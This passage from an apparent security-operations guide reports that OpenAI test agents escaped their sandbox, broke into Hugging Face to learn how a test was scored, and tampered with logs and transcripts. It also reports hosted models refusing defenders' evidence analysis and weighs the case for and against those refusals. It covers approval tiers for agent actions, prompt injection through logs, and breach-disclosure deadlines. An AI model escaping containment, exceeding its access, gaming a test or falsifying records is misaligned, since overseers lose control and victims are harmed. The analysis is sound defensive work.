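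Nobody has yet tested the method with analysts in a working security operations center. Hammar told Help Net Security that operators should check the suggestions against the evidence, and that fully autonomous response was unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much.

### Declining to act when predictions disagree

The first method always picks one of its candidates, even if all of them are poor. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, added a way to abstain. The model predicts how much time would remain after each candidate, and the software converts the spread of those predictions into a consistency score:

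λ = exp(−β × the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean)

The score is 1 if the predictions are identical and approaches 0 as they differ more. The researchers set both β and the threshold to 0.9.

| Predicted time left after each of three candidates | Consistency score | Decision at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.00 | Choose an action |
| 10, 10, 11 | 0.82 | Abstain |
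| 10, 11, 12 | 0.55 | Abstain |
| 5, 60, 120 | about 0 | Abstain |

This is a strict test. The paper gives the third row as an example of similar predictions, but the system would abstain even there.

When the system abstains, it asks for feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen. The feedback can come from an expert or from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network where the software can try the action safely. The model uses the feedback to propose new candidates until the score is high enough. The researchers prove that this process eventually settles on a good action, assuming the model learns from feedback as an ideal statistician would and the feedback is right on average.

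A team sets the threshold from past cases in which the system's chosen action was hallucinated. Suppose it has nine such cases, with these consistency scores:

0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.72, 0.90

The team wants the system to act on at most 20% of bad choices. To set the threshold, it calculates (n + 1)(1 − κ) and rounds up, where n is the number of past cases (nine) and κ is the limit (0.2). This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.72. If a new bad choice comes from the same kind of situation, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps below, between and above the nine old scores. Two of those gaps are above 0.72, so the chance that the system acts on the bad choice is 20%.

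A lower limit requires more cases, at least 19 for a limit of 5% and at least 99 for 1%, because with fewer the rule makes the system always abstain. The researchers used a limit of 5% and 100 cases that they had checked by hand.

In tests, the average recovery time fell to 12.02 actions, and abstaining reduced the share of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The comparison with the large models is somewhat unfair because the feedback explained why a proposed action would or wouldn't work. The large models evidently got no such help, since their scores are the same as in the first study.

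### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit applies to the chance that the system acts when its preferred action is bad. A security manager would probably want to know what share of the actions it takes are bad, which also depends on how often it acts on good choices. Suppose the system makes 1,000 choices, of which 200 are bad. It acts on at most about ten of the bad ones. If it acts on ten bad choices and 400 good ones, about 2% of its actions are bad. If it is more cautious and acts on only 90 good ones, 10% of its actions are bad.

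The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. It can fail when the company moves to a new cloud service, replaces the model or faces an unfamiliar attack, which is when a team may most want help. A high score also doesn't rule out a mistake shared by all the predictions. If the model misreads the logs and predicts the same quick recovery for three useless actions, the score is still 1.

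The limit also applies to one decision at a time. If 2% of actions are hallucinated and errors are independent, a 12-action plan has about a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated action.

Finally, an action can speed up recovery and still be the wrong choice. In these tests, cutting off the order server and blocking a single address each count as one unit. Hammar and colleagues point out that an organisation can add costs such as lost service to the calculation. It would have to estimate those costs for its own systems, as with the dollar figures in the earlier example.

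### Deciding which actions need approval

Since no planner can rule out bad actions, a team also has to limit what the agent may do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and IT systems, recommends that the agent propose actions and the surrounding system permit or block them. The survey separates low-risk actions, which can be reversed by a well-tested method, from high-risk ones such as permanent configuration changes.

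Official guidance takes a similar approach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes this advice:

- Classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether people can reverse it.
- Require a person's approval before any high-impact action.
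- Let designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, never the agent.
- Hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
- Make the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain.
- Start with little autonomy and extend or withdraw it as results come in.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, that advice would rule out letting an agent isolate an important server, and perhaps letting it read many security logs.

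*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) proposes three levels of oversight. The agent can look up indicators and write summaries on its own, an analyst must countersign reversible containment, and a named person must approve anything that affects customers or is hard to reverse. But the main agent assigns each action to a level, partly according to its confidence in the finding. This seems to conflict with the agencies' advice, because an overconfident agent could assign a risky action to the wrong level. Using a fixed list in ordinary code to assign the levels avoids this problem.

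*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design in which an agent working alone can take only reversible actions, such as ending a session. The agent must also write a script to undo each action, and the system first tries the action in a digital twin. This trial is meant to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which translates names into network addresses. Isolating it is technically reversible but could stop most of the company's work. A team therefore has to consider the damage an action could do before it is reversed, and test the undo script, since the agent may have written it incorrectly.

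Applied to the payroll intrusion, these principles might give the following rules.

| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | Can the team undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs, look up an address | Almost none | Nothing to undo | Agent alone |
| End the clerk's sessions | The clerk signs in again | Yes | Agent alone |
| Disable the clerk's account | The clerk can't work | Yes | Agent alone, with an immediate call to the analyst on duty |
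| Remove the forwarding rule | Some mail goes missing | Yes, if the agent saves a copy first | Analyst |
| Cut off the order server | Sales stop | The connection, but not the lost sales | Named manager |
| Wipe the clerk's laptop | Evidence and files disappear | No | Named manager, after somebody copies the disk |

The approver has to be reachable. If the only person who can authorise cutting off the server is asleep at 03:12, ransomware may spread until morning. An organisation can appoint a deputy, or agree in advance on narrow conditions under which software may isolate the server without waiting for approval.

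Approval is also a weak safeguard if automation bias leads the approver to accept whatever the agent recommends. The approval request should therefore show the evidence for the action, the service it would stop and how to restore it. If the team records every containment action and whether somebody later reversed it as a mistake, it can measure its own error rate for each type of action before giving the agent more freedom.

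## What happens when the evidence is attack material?

A hosted model may refuse to examine the evidence of an intrusion, because an attack command looks the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its staff moved the work to a model on their own machines and reconstructed much of the intrusion within hours. The public account still changed several times over the next six weeks, mostly because other organisations held some of the records.

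### When did a person see the alert?

The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face knew none of this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July.

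A language model had helped to raise the alarm. Hugging Face uses one to triage signals from its systems, and says a combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the case, explains on the SANS site that the agents' early probing produced only weak signals, each below the threshold for escalation.

But the finding didn't reach a person quickly enough. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later technical report, describes a security agent that correctly connected the signals. The system then misjudged their severity and didn't page the person on call. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* gives the same explanation. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), however, nothing connected the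 signals during the attack. Hugging Face's first statement fits the ZenML version better. None of these accounts makes clear whether the language model or a fixed rule set the severity.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. Staff cut off their access on Monday 13 July, some time before the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC. These accounts don't give the hour of the alert or of the first human response. Hugging Face wrote that Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests people noticed it on Monday. By then the agents would have been inside for most of the weekend.

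Even a half-day delay would have been damaging, because the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several server clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's August report on the incident. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. A benchmark would probably have counted this case as a success, since the software did flag the attack. A SOC therefore also needs to measure the time from a correct verdict to the first human action.

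On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff that something was probing machines in the company's research network. They traced the activity to a run of the same cyber test, and the person on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

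### Why did the hosted models refuse?

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered the agents' log from an outside server the agents had used as a base. The log held more than 17,000 events, too many to read by hand in a reasonable time, so the staff gave it to analysis agents running on commercial models. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

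A responder might copy a scrambled command from the log and ask a model what it does. The answer could show which password file the intruder read. But an attacker whose command isn't working could send the same text and learn how to fix it. The model can't verify who is asking or where the log came from, and an attacker can easily claim to be a responder. Hugging Face says that the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

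Routine triage probably causes fewer refusals than reconstructing an attack, because many alerts contain little more than a login or an address. Reconstruction requires the team to submit large amounts of working attack code, so the model is most likely to refuse during a serious incident.

Benchmarks from 2026 give only a rough idea of how often models refuse. GPT-5 objected to some of the SIABench questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on one of the ten SecRespond servers on every attempt. Ten servers are too few to estimate a rate, but the repeated refusals suggest that refusal depends on the material. If so, repeating the request won't help, and a team whose evidence triggers refusals can't rely on a low average rate.

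### What GLM-5.2 did

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own servers. The analysis agents reconstructed the order of events, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody repeated the work by hand for comparison.

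GLM-5.2 was most useful for identifying stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The intruder had encoded much of the stolen material, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. Replacing only those would have left the rest in use. According to ZenML, GLM-5.2 helped the team work out the encoding and recover its key, which had leaked into the logs. Hugging Face also replaced credentials more widely in case the analysis had missed any.

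The team checked the model's work by matching the reconstructed actions against Hugging Face's own platform logs, according to the company's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The same principle applies to matching every indicator in a draft to a record. The summary says the team decoded most, but not all, of the hidden material, so the intruder may have done more than the reconstruction contains.

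Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Testing matters because open models vary a lot and, as the ALERT-BENCH results showed, a larger one isn't always better. Hugging Face had the hardware and skills to set up a large model during an emergency, which isn't typical.

### Who else sees the evidence?

Incident logs often contain passwords that still work, access keys and customers' personal data. A team that sends these logs to a hosted model gives another company a copy. Hugging Face says that when it used GLM-5.2, "no attacker data, and none of the credentials it referenced, left our environment".

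That statement can only cover the work done after the switch. A provider has to receive a request before its guardrails can block it, so whatever the staff sent to the commercial models had already left the company. Hugging Face doesn't say in the disclosure whether those first requests contained live credentials. A team that wants to try a hosted model first could revoke secrets or replace them with placeholders before sending anything.

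The provider may turn out to be a party to the incident. Nobody at Hugging Face knew on 16 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If the staff had used OpenAI's models for the analysis, they would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

Even with a local model, an intruder with administrator access to the network might be able to read the analysis as it is written, so the model should run on machines separate from the compromised ones.

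### For and against the refusals

*Refused at the Worst Moment* (2026), by the security vendor Zenity, argues that the safeguards slowed the defenders and had no effect on the attacker. Lee considers the refusals more important than the break-in. Hugging Face is more moderate, describing a gap that companies should plan for but adding, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

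Facts that emerged later weaken the complaint about the attacker. Hugging Face had assumed that the intruder was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. But OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for the test and turned off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the usual safeguards were not fully in place to stop the attack. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, though it has an interest in saying so.

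The refusals may also have done limited harm in this case. The staff were already stopping the intrusion when they recovered the agents' log, so the refusals probably delayed them more in reconstructing the intrusion than in containing it. Hugging Face does not say how much time was lost. A company that could not run its own model would have lost much more time, and it might have had to decide which passwords to replace, or what to tell its customers, without knowing what the intruder took.

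The case for refusals depends on how much they hinder attackers. If GLM-5.2 can decode an intruder's commands for a defender, it can presumably help an attacker write them, and Kaspersky argues that open models are already good enough for real attacks. If so, refusals by hosted models hinder attackers only to the extent that hosted models are better than open ones. Refusals could still be worthwhile if hosted models are much better, since misuse of one capable model could do more damage than a delayed investigation.

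As a compromise, providers offer trusted-access programmes, in which they check a security team's identity in advance and relax some restrictions for its account. The provider then knows who is asking, which it can't tell from the request alone, but the team has to apply before it needs the help. An intruder who steals the account could get the same access, and the evidence still goes to another company. Lee is sceptical of relying on these programmes, writing that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". A team could sensibly have both trusted access and a tested fallback model, and use the hosted model when it doesn't refuse and the evidence isn't too sensitive to send.

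### How the account changed

Hugging Face published a much fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July and corrected it over the following days. OpenAI published its own report in August, as did two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Staff from the two groups spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

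| Subject | First disclosure, 16 July | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | OpenAI's agents, running on two models |
| Duration | "Over a weekend" | Two and a half days inside Hugging Face, four and a half in all |
| Recorded events | More than 17,000 | About 17,600 |
| Way in | Two flaws in dataset processing that let the intruder run code | Two flaws in dataset processing, one of which only exposed files |
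| Customer content | Still under assessment | Five datasets accessed |
| Number of agents | No count | About 700 |
| Public models and packages | No sign of tampering | No sign of tampering |

The first disclosure was right about most of what it covered. One exception was the phrase "tens of thousands of automated actions", which Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated. The full reconstruction recovered 17,613 actions.

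The duration caused more confusion. The agents were active from 9 to 13 July, but they spent the first two days outside Hugging Face, setting up their base and looking for a way in. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to separate the two periods. The original "over a weekend" was quite close to the corrected figure for the time inside. Separating the periods affects which logs a team has to search and which customers it has to consider.

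Hugging Face could not have counted the agents from its own records, because it saw only the shared base and the activity on its systems. It therefore wrote of "the agent" in its July report. The agents had coordinated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

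The apparent motive changed for a similar reason. Hugging Face said that, "as far as we were able to infer", the intruder wanted to steal the answers to the test. The outside investigators, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Other corrections protected companies that had done nothing wrong. News reports said the agents had also got into the systems of Modal, a cloud computing company. On 29 July, Hugging Face edited its report to clarify that the agents had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left open, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. Forlini calls this a quiet edit. The next day, Hugging Face clarified that the test's maintainers had no part in running it at OpenAI. It also stopped calling the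 five datasets answer keys and wrote only that they seemed to be connected with the test. Readers can follow such changes more easily if each one is dated, and a company may also have a legal duty to update a formal notice.

Some true statements in these accounts are easy to misread. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised software change had shipped. Noze reports this as a finding that there were no unauthorised commits or branches. But OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private repositories, changed a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. The proposal was then closed without a release. A summary that said only "no sign of tampering" would mislead readers about the break-in, even though it would be accurate about the public software.

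None of these accounts attributes a change to a mistake by GLM-5.2. Most of the changes came from records that Hugging Face didn't have on 16 July, and the rest corrected people's wording. This is only weak evidence that the model made few errors, because Hugging Face's disclosure and summary give no error rate and the staff may have corrected some errors before publication.

The two companies connected their investigations through exact matches in their evidence, not through an AI-written narrative. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because the intruder had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its evidence. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face a few days earlier, but only as a customer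 asking whether the breach affected its data. Its report dates that first contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against*, dates it to 16 July, citing OpenAI's conference talk.

### Evidence written by the intruder

Some of the evidence was misleading, apparently by accident. Lee writes that the agents left behind long passages of their own reasoning, along with test code that looked just like a rootkit, malware that hides an intruder's presence. Hugging Face couldn't reliably tell the test code from a real rootkit, so it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding is expensive, but it doesn't depend on a person or machine interpreting every file correctly.

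The agents' records were not fully reliable either. The outside investigators found that some agents had tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An analysis model that summarises a falsified record faithfully will still produce a false account, and checking the summary against the record will not reveal the error. The team needs a second source that the intruder could not have changed, such as network logs stored on a separate system.

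Attackers write some of the text in ordinary logs, and that text can sway the model that reads it. The software should therefore pass log text to the model as data, clearly separated from the team's instructions, though the model may still treat some of it as instructions. Limiting the model's permissions reduces the damage if this happens. A model that can only read logs can reach a wrong verdict, but it can't delete evidence or disable an account. Before the team acts on a verdict, ordinary software or a person should check it against fields that the organisation's own systems fill in, such as the time of a login and whether it succeeded. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to alter those fields too, so the safest copy is one sent off the machine before the intrusion.

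## What do disclosure deadlines require, and when do they start?

After an intrusion, a company may have to warn a cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, a data protection authority within 72 hours and investors within four business days. Most of these limits start when the organisation is reasonably sure that something reportable has happened, rather than at the alert, which leaves time for a short investigation. The American limit for telling investors starts later, when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors.

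### The main rules in December 2026

One intrusion can fall under several laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. NIS2, an EU directive that each member state turns into national law, mostly covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Banks, insurers and other financial firms report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected devices.

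| Rule | What starts the time limit | Time limit | Recipient | Minimum content | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority | Nature and approximate size of the breach, contact point, likely consequences, measures taken | In phases, without undue further delay |
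| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | Affected people | The same in plain language, without the numbers | No set procedure |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | National response team or authority | First, any suspicion of malice or cross-border effects; then severity, impact and available indicators of compromise | Final report a month after the notification |
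| DORA | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 after awareness | Financial supervisor | Description, times of detection and classification, criteria met | Second report within 72 hours of the first, final report a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Awareness of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | National response team and the EU agency ENISA | First, a short warning; then the nature of the problem and the measures taken | Final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or a month after the notification for an incident |
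| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company's decision that an incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing | Material aspects of its nature, scope, timing and impact | Amendment within four business days of obtaining missing information |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred; payment of a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours | The US agency CISA | Description of the incident, affected systems and the attacker's methods | Prompt report of substantial new or different information |
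| California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | Discovery or notification of a breach | 30 calendar days | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | What happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing, what people can do, whom to contact | No set procedure |
| UK GDPR, Article 33 | As in the EU | 72 hours, where feasible | Information Commissioner | As in the EU | In phases |
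| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | Awareness of an incident that significantly affects an essential service | 72 hours | Sector regulator | Service affected, time, duration, nature and impact | No fixed schedule |

Some of these duties are recent. DORA has applied since January 2025, and the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. California's 30-day limit took effect on 1 January 2026. Before that, the law required companies to notify people without unreasonable delay but set no specific number of days. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send the attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days.

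The US incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure is still unfinished. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a proposed rule in April 2024. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. Its new target was May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). CISA then held town halls on narrowing the rule's scope and burden. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) read the town halls as a sign of what the final rule may change.

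CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the text was not public, so the table's details on content and updates could change. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can do so voluntarily, on a form where, since November, they have been asked to describe the attacker's behaviour using MITRE's catalogue of techniques.

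Article 33 of the UK GDPR keeps the EU's 72-hour deadline for notifying the Commissioner of a personal data breach, and its exception for breaches unlikely to put anybody at risk. For essential services, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed an initial notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, much as in NIS2.

### When is an organisation "aware" of a breach?

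Under Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. The GDPR doesn't define awareness, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, defines it in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). Under the guidelines, an organisation is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has occurred" and that it has led to "personal data being compromised".

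The test has two parts because a security incident doesn't always involve personal data. An intruder who reaches a test server containing only sample records has caused an incident but no personal data breach. Under the GDPR, unauthorised access to personal data is a breach even if the company has no evidence that the intruder copied any of it.

The EDPB allows an organisation a short investigation after the first suspicion, whether that comes from a customer, a journalist or its own systems, and doesn't count it as aware of a breach during this period. The guidelines set no general limit in hours, but in one of their examples somebody phones a bank to say they have received another customer's statement, and the bank completes its investigation within 24 hours. The investigation only has to establish whether a breach has occurred. Working out the full extent of the breach comes later and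 doesn't pause the 72-hour deadline.

Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* warns that companies probably can't delay notification until they have assessed the harm, since the EDPB says notification need not wait for a full assessment of risk and impact.

Suppose an intruder enters a payroll clerk's account at 03:12 on a Tuesday. An analyst opens the alert at 08:30 and at 09:40 reaches the clerk, who confirms that the sign-in wasn't theirs. The mailbox contains colleagues' bank details. We think the company is aware of the breach from 09:40, because it then knows that a stranger had access to personal data, even if it takes until Thursday to list the messages the intruder opened. According to Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, the 72 hours start at the next full hour and continue through weekends and public holidays.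 The company therefore has until 10:00 on Friday to notify the authority, and must do so sooner if it can.

Leaving the alert unopened until Thursday would not safely postpone the deadline. The EDPB points out that, under the GDPR, organisations should have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. If an organisation neglects a warning and a breach later comes to light, an authority can treat the delay as a failure to notify.

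Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied this reasoning to Twitter in December 2020. Lawyers at Twitter's American parent company had concluded on 3 January 2019 that a software fault was probably a reportable breach. Nobody added the data protection officer to the ticket, by mistake, so the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for the data, learned of the breach only on 7 January. It notified the commission the next day. The commission found that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest and fined it €450,000. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a company with the paging failure that Hugging Face had in July 2026.

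An outside supplier that processes data for a company, such as a payroll provider, has to tell the company about a breach without undue delay, but there is no fixed limit in hours. The EDPB considers the company aware, in principle, once the supplier has told it. Many companies therefore set a time limit in the contract.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The 72-hour limit may become longer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, it would extend the GDPR limit for breach notices to 96 hours, raise the threshold for notifying, and introduce a single EU website for filing. Organisations currently notify the authority unless a risk to people is unlikely. Under the proposal they would notify it only if a high risk is likely, which is already the threshold for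 telling the people affected. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* calls this a significant change because the present threshold is low.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It also wants a 96-hour deadline and would revise which breaches organisations have to report, according to *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (DiarioSabemos, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that the Council rejected the single website in favour of an entry point in each country. Six governments, including those of Germany and France, had argued that the real problem is that the underlying reporting rules differ, which one website wouldn't fix (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)*, 2026).

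Alston & Bird note that the proposed website would change how organisations file reports but leave EU deadlines outside the GDPR unchanged. A hospital that lost patient records in a significant incident would still have to send its NIS2 warning within 24 hours, even if the GDPR's 72-hour deadline changed.

All of this is still a proposal, so the payroll company's deadline remains Friday morning. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can begin only after the Parliament agrees on its position, which it had not done when the Council announced its own in October. The EDPB has also drafted a common template for breach notices and opened it for comment in June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

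### Significant incidents, major incidents and reasonable belief

The NIS2 deadline also starts when the organisation becomes aware, but of a significant incident rather than a personal data breach. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. An attack can therefore be reportable before it has done serious harm. For example, if an intruder gains administrator rights over a hospital's booking system but hasn't yet used them, the hospital may already have to send a warning.

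A 2024 EU regulation covering cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses describes awareness in nearly the same terms as the EDPB. A business must assess a suspicious event promptly, and it is aware once it is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty on software flaws also depends on evidence. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that somebody has used it to attack a system without the owner's permission, so finding the flaw with a scanner is not enough.

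DORA adds a formal step between awareness and the notice, in which the firm classifies the incident. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either an attacker has got into the firm's systems in a way that may lead to data loss, or the incident crosses at least two other thresholds. These thresholds include costs above €100,000 and effects on more than 10% of the clients who use the service.

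A firm must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, the report is due within four hours of classification. The deadlines below are for a bank that became aware of an incident at 09:40 on Tuesday.

| Bank classifies the incident as major | First report due | Reason |
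|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 15:00 | Tuesday 19:00 | Four hours after classification |
| Wednesday 08:00 | Wednesday 09:40 | 24 hours after awareness |
| Thursday 10:00 | Thursday 14:00 | Late classification, so four hours from then |

A bank has to state in its report when it detected the incident and when it classified it. The supervisor can then ask about any gap, which matters because the rule in the last row might tempt a bank to classify slowly. Smaller financial firms whose deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday can usually report by noon on the next working day, but banks can't use this extension for the first two reports.

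Under CIRCIA, the 72 hours will start when an organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. This can be later than the discovery of the incident, which Davis Wright Tremaine give as the starting point. In the proposed rule, CISA said that an organisation may need some preliminary analysis to form this belief. It expected technical staff rather than executives to do the analysis, and expected it to take hours rather than days. On that reading, a company couldn't delay the deadline by waiting for its board to meet. Reasonable belief also seems a lower standard than reasonable certainty, though the two may often lead to the same conclusion after a few hours' work on the same logs.

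### When is an incident material to investors?

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, requires companies with publicly traded securities to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. A company that makes this determination on a Thursday has until the following Wednesday.

American courts consider a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would see it as significantly altering the total mix of information available. An incident can be material even if the financial loss is small, because harm to a company's reputation, customer relationships or competitive position can be enough, as can the prospect of lawsuits. Related intrusions can be material together even if each is minor.

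This test can give the opposite result from the GDPR. The payroll intrusion is probably reportable to a data protection authority, because bank details expose employees to fraud, but a large company's investors would hardly care about one mailbox. A two-day factory stoppage could be material to investors without involving personal data.

Since the company makes the decision that starts the deadline, the SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. When the SEC adopted the rule, its examples of unreasonable delay included deliberately postponing the meeting of the board committee responsible for the decision. A company that already knows enough to decide also may not wait until it knows the full extent of the incident. For example, a company that learns its most important customer database has been stolen can usually judge that the theft is material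 before it has counted the records.

In the rule's first months, several companies used Item 1.05 for incidents that they described as immaterial or hadn't yet assessed. Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked them in May 2024 to report such incidents under Item 8.01, a heading for voluntary disclosures, so that investors could distinguish them from material ones. If a company later decides the incident is material, it still has to file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that decision.

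A company can delay an Item 1.05 filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. An ongoing investigation alone does not justify a delay.

### Which rules accept an incomplete first notice?

Most of these regimes allow the first notice to be incomplete. Under the GDPR, an organisation that can't supply everything within 72 hours can send the rest in phases. It may give approximate numbers of people and records, and must give reasons if the notice itself is late. Under EDPB guidance, if further investigation shows that no breach occurred, the organisation can tell the authority, which records the incident accordingly, and there is no penalty for having reported it.

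NIS2 requires organisations to report in stages. The 24-hour warning can be very short, since it has to cover little more than whether the organisation suspects an attack and whether other countries might be affected. An initial assessment of severity and impact is due within 72 hours, and the root cause can wait for the final report. If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of finishing its work on the incident. DORA also requires a second report, even if nothing has changed since the first. A financial firm that finds an incident never met the criteria for a major incident can reclassify it and tell the supervisor.

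Item 1.05 also allows an incomplete filing, but investors read it immediately. A company that doesn't yet know the impact has to say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out. It may leave out technical details of its systems or its response if publishing them would hinder the response. CIRCIA requires supplementary reports whenever substantial new or different information becomes available, until the organisation tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

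California's law comes closest to requiring a complete report in a single notice. It has no procedure for a second notice, but it lets a company take longer than 30 days if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems, or if the police ask it to wait. This makes sense for letters to the public, because a person wrongly told that their bank details were stolen may close the account before a correction arrives, whereas a regulator can easily handle a correction.

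### What happens if the notice is wrong?

An organization that is allowed to leave details out of a disclosure still can't give a false impression. On the day after an attack, "We have not yet determined whether the intruder took customer data" is incomplete but accurate, while "We have no evidence that the intruder took customer data" may mislead readers if nobody has looked.

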